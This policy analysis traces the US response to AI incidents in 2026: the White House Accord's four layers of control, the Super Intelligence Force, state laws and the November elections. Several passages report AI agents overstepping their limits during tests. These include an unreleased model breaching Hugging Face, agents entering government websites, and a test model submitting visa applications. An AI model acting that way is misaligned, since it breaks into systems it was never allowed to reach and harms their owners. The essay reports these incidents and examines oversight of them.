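The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also made it a priority to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". This was evidently aimed at criminals, and it is less clear what prosecutors should do when a company's agents break in during a test and nobody at the company meant them to.

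Also in June, the Commerce Department put temporary export controls on two Anthropic models. Accounts of its reasons differ, so the episode is poor evidence for any one explanation of why officials act. It does show that the government could impose a compulsory restriction on particular models without waiting for Congress.

### July to September: break-ins and warnings

The Hugging Face breach began during an internal OpenAI evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The test used a model that OpenAI had not released.

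Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after an incident. A company that defied an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day.

As introduced, however, the bill would probably not cover the breach that preceded it. It excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The system must also have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model, however capable, might therefore fall outside the law during its first months on sale.

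Axios reported in September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had begun investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the disclosure cannot have started the inquiry. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FTC then subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents.

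Public attention increased sharply in September. An Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI threatened human existence, and the resignation went viral (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Companies disclosed further cases of agents breaching outside systems, including government websites, during tests, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

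Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax", and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. On 22 September Trump said his administration would monitor the industry closely through the Justice Department. A week later he signed an agreement that left most of the monitoring to the companies themselves.

### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out its four layers of control:

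1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as deployment. They should prevent models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

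The Accord's controls apply during training, so they cover unreleased models, which no federal agency has a specific duty to monitor. But the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to share the auditor's findings with the government or the public.

At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, CNA reports. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by that date. The deadline makes it easier to check whether the companies keep their promises, although they will write the standards themselves.

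In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance defended the approach, praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

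The Accord may have more legal effect than the word "voluntary" implies. Arnold & Porter's lawyers point out that regulators or private parties could sue a signatory that broke its commitments for deceptive practices. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could act against a listed company whose public promises were materially misleading. Courts and insurers might also come to treat the four layers as the normal standard of care, even for companies that did not sign. A company could reduce the risk by promising less. No case has yet tested these possibilities, and lawyers have an interest in pointing them out to clients.

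### A new name, and a missing definition

Executive Order 14434, signed the same day, made "Super Intelligence" the federal term for AI. The order changed no law and put no obligation on companies. For now, the term has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence".

The order also gave the president's science and technology assistant 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, he had to assess in the proposal whether the new definition should modify or replace the existing one, and which other laws would need to change. No proposal appears to have been published by early December, but the order required him only to send the text to the president, so he may have met the deadline.

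Congress would have to enact the definition before it had any legal effect. A broad definition could bring ordinary software under laws meant for AI, while a narrow one could exclude some current systems. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) adds that federal language could drift away from the terms in state laws and international standards. The change is already unhelpful for surveys that ask forecasters when "super intelligence" will arrive, because official American usage now applies the term to AI that has existed for decades.

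### What the Super Intelligence Force has to do

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who used to run the SEC. DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Clayton now also leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

The charter aims to prepare responses to advanced AI threats and to avoid regulatory burdens that hinder competition, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that officials told the *Journal* industry would remain the main manager of risk.

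These aims can conflict. If the task force decided that companies should report every serious break-in, it would be planning for a threat by adding a regulation. The charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches and attempts to get round safeguards.

CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* describes how the task force's work is divided. The last column compares each leader's usual agency with the charter's aims.

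| Leader | Usual job | Task | Which aim the agency serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of National Intelligence | Carrying out the Accord, with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross | Planning for threats |
| Emil Michael, vice-chair | Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | Reporting and response | Planning for threats, though the Pentagon also wants to adopt AI faster |
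| Scott Kupor, vice-chair | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Critical infrastructure | Neither directly, since the office manages the federal workforce |
| Andrew Ferguson, vice-chair | Chairman of the FTC | Law enforcement and responsibility | Partly planning for threats, by enforcing existing consumer law |

None of these agencies exists to prevent overregulation. That aim comes from the president, which supports Stephen Krasner's argument that presidents can overrule agencies' own preferences.

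Of the four leaders, Kupor is the oddest match for his task. The Department of Homeland Security has the closest relationship with the owners of power grids and hospitals, but none of the leaders comes from that department or from the Commerce Department, whose centre tests advanced models. Both departments can still contribute, and the task force plans to work with Homeland Security.

David Sacks, the investor who warned earlier in the year that overzealous testing would slow the industry, will lead a study of AI risks. This is probably the report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models that the task force requested from the president's council of science advisers, which he co-chairs. He could still produce a fair assessment, but outside reviewers would make it easier to trust.

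Condoleezza Rice is another external participant. As National Security Advisor in 2001, she did not think it was her job to coordinate domestic agencies against al-Qaeda. The new task force is meant to provide that kind of coordination for AI.

The Super Intelligence Force's report to Trump must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Under the cost-benefit rule *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, officials have asked explicitly about *C*, the cost of acting, and have also asked about the kinds of loss AI might cause. The published descriptions include no request for probabilities by date, so the report could satisfy the charter without a timeline.

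The 120 days end on 12 February 2027 if counted from the charter's adoption. The companies are due to finish their minimum standards 12 days earlier, possibly before the government has finished describing the risks. The White House can extend the task force or move its work to a permanent agency. If it does neither, no body would be responsible for following up the report.

### Reporting incidents without a duty to report

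The task force's most specific early work concerned incidents. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Stan reports that the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael's committee will design a way for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (successful attempts to get round a model's safeguards).

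On 16 October three federal agencies published ten practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions without being instructed to. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) describes them as covering training and evaluation, where the Hugging Face breach began. In this respect they are more relevant to the breach than the Kill Switch Act is, but they are voluntary.

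Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's duties, which include setting enforcement priorities and advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force can also ask prosecutors to notify it before they open AI investigations or bring charges. This could prevent two offices from pursuing the same case, or give senior officials an early chance to discourage one.

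### Critics and defenders of the task force

Democrats say the task force cannot replace enforceable rules. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or was a public relations exercise.

Clayton's defence is that the United States will be better able to deal with AI's risks if it leads in the technology, and that "the risk of not being first is high". He expects companies and officials to develop controls through dialogue, as banks and regulators did with financial risk models. Dialogue has practical advantages because companies know their systems better than officials do and can change a voluntary standard faster than Congress can amend a law.

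Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, thinks the likely result is a self-regulatory organisation run by the six companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), he compares it with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which Clayton oversaw at the SEC. Nguyen thinks self-regulation can be effective but sees several risks. If the companies alone define safety, they may focus on a few measures, such as hacking ability and whether AI can develop itself. Security officials would also want to know whether a model could reveal classified insights, and civil society groups would want to know whether it leaks personal information.

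He recommends bringing in a national laboratory, public-interest groups and allies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. They could speak out publicly or appeal to a government overseer if the companies rejected their advice.

The financial comparison supports both Clayton and the critics. The financial authority has thousands of members and an independent board, and it answers to a regulator with legal powers. An AI body with six founding members and no such regulator would lack the features that make the financial authority credible. The task force could recommend adding those features, but that would probably require an act of Congress.

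### What the states did

Trump had already tried to limit state regulation of AI in December 2025. The White House's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that 50 sets of rules would make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. That is a fair concern, but Congress had not supplied a national alternative, and states continued to act.

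Most of their new measures concerned harm to consumers, particularly children. New York passed a law that bars companies from offering minors chatbots with certain unsafe features, such as those that encourage self-harm or secrecy. The law takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October over its claims about ChatGPT's safety, and Texas followed nine days later. Florida went further and asked for an order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. The attorneys general of Florida and Texas were Republicans, so opposition to AI companies was not confined to one party.

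Virginia came closest to acting on a forecast. Governor Abigail Spanberger ordered a statewide plan for AI-related cyberattacks that must consider recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their own successors. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) reports that officials will receive risk briefings at least quarterly and hold an exercise at least once a year. Virginia will also ask AI companies for the confidential reports they give to the European AI Office and to New York under its RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI models. Virginia can't compel companies to share these reports, but asking is an inexpensive way for a state without its own testing centre to learn what better-equipped regulators know.

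The Virginia directive meets the definition of institutional action because it gives named officials a plan to adopt and recurring duties to carry out. It prepares the state for an attack at an unknown date and does not restrict what companies can build.

### What the November elections changed

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They gained six governorships, for a total of 30. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

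That poll result is weak evidence of concern about transformative AI, because someone worried about electricity prices near a data centre could have given the same answer as someone worried about human extinction. Politicians may still act on the result, since they respond to what they think voters want.

The most immediate change is in oversight. From January, Democratic committee chairs can summon executives and demand documents without Trump's agreement. They have promised to examine how companies disclose safety incidents, among other subjects. House leaders have not decided whether to create a special AI committee. Some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions, a habit James Q. Wilson also described in government agencies.

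Passing laws will be harder. El Cronista reports that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress. If every member voted and all Democrats supported an override, they would need another 31 votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even without a veto, they would usually need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill.

Members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members in November. It plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and inform Congress's response.

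The elections also changed the bargaining over existing bills. House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill from the summer before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). It would give the Commerce Department's testing centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times what it receives now. This is one of the smaller and less disputed AI measures before Congress, and it could considerably narrow the gap between what the centre has to test and what it can afford to test.

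Trahan had written another bill, the FRONTIER Act, with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The original version would have barred states from adding their own requirements on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. After the elections she proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws and require audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him.

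Amodei offered a more detailed plan on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists its main elements. Companies would assess risks before training or internally deploying advanced models, independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Unlike most of the other proposals, such a rule would apply before release.

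Amodei has a commercial interest in how Congress regulates his industry, and Anthropic was expected to sell shares to the public soon. But the waiting period would also slow Anthropic, which says it has already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He still opposes a general pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. Sanders plans to reintroduce their bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most researchers would call that AGI, so the ban would cover AI much less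 advanced than its title suggests.

### Forecasts, incidents or votes?

Three explanations for the autumn decisions are plausible: officials took the forecasts seriously, they reacted to the incidents, or they wanted to reassure voters.

The case that forecasts influenced government decisions rests mainly on September's warnings. Trump signed the Accord 17 days after Amodei's essay, and the Accord's external auditors resemble the outside evaluators Amodei had requested. But in March 2025 Anthropic had already given the government an early date for powerful AI, and 18 months passed without a similar agreement. The Accord and the published accounts of the charter do not mention a date for AGI. If Amodei influenced the Accord or the charter, it was probably by proposing a measure officials could adopt rather than by persuading them of a timeline.

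Incidents explain the content of the decisions better. The Accord includes controls against unintended hacking, Michael's committee is designing a system for reporting breaches, and the October practices deal with agents that act without instructions, all of which closely match what had gone wrong. However, the June order on hacking came before the Hugging Face breach, so officials were already worried about AI and cybersecurity. The breach also did not produce a quick presidential decision on its own, since the Accord came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed it.

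Electoral pressure could explain the delay. The Accord came five weeks before the vote, after Trump had first dismissed the warnings. Less than a week before the Accord, Sanders had urged candidates to start talking about AI (Wu 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). A public ceremony with the companies' leaders let Trump respond without supporting a law that he and many Republicans opposed. But his officials continued to work on the Accord in December, after the election, which counts against this explanation. They may have been keeping a commitment or hoping to discourage the new Congress from passing something stricter.

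The timing cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the warnings, new incidents and election campaign all came in September. It also cannot rule out causes that outsiders didn't see, such as a classified briefing or a conversation between Trump and an executive. An event can come shortly before a decision without causing it.

The November chip rule is an example of that last problem. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials suspected that a former executive at a large Nvidia customer was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive. Commerce issued its rule 18 days later, during a scandal that led both parties to demand tighter controls. Officials may well have started work on the rule before the story appeared, because 18 days is a short time to write such a rule, although the order of events suggests a fast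 reaction.

The wording of the decisions is better evidence of what influenced officials than the timing is. On that basis, incidents probably had the most influence on what officials addressed, and the election may have influenced when they acted. The evidence that AGI forecasts had a direct effect is the weakest of the three, though forecasts may have made the break-ins seem more alarming. These judgements cover a few months in one country, and internal records could overturn them. Congressional investigators may obtain some of those records in 2027, including drafts of the Accord that would show which terms officials wanted before the Hugging Face breach and which they added afterwards.
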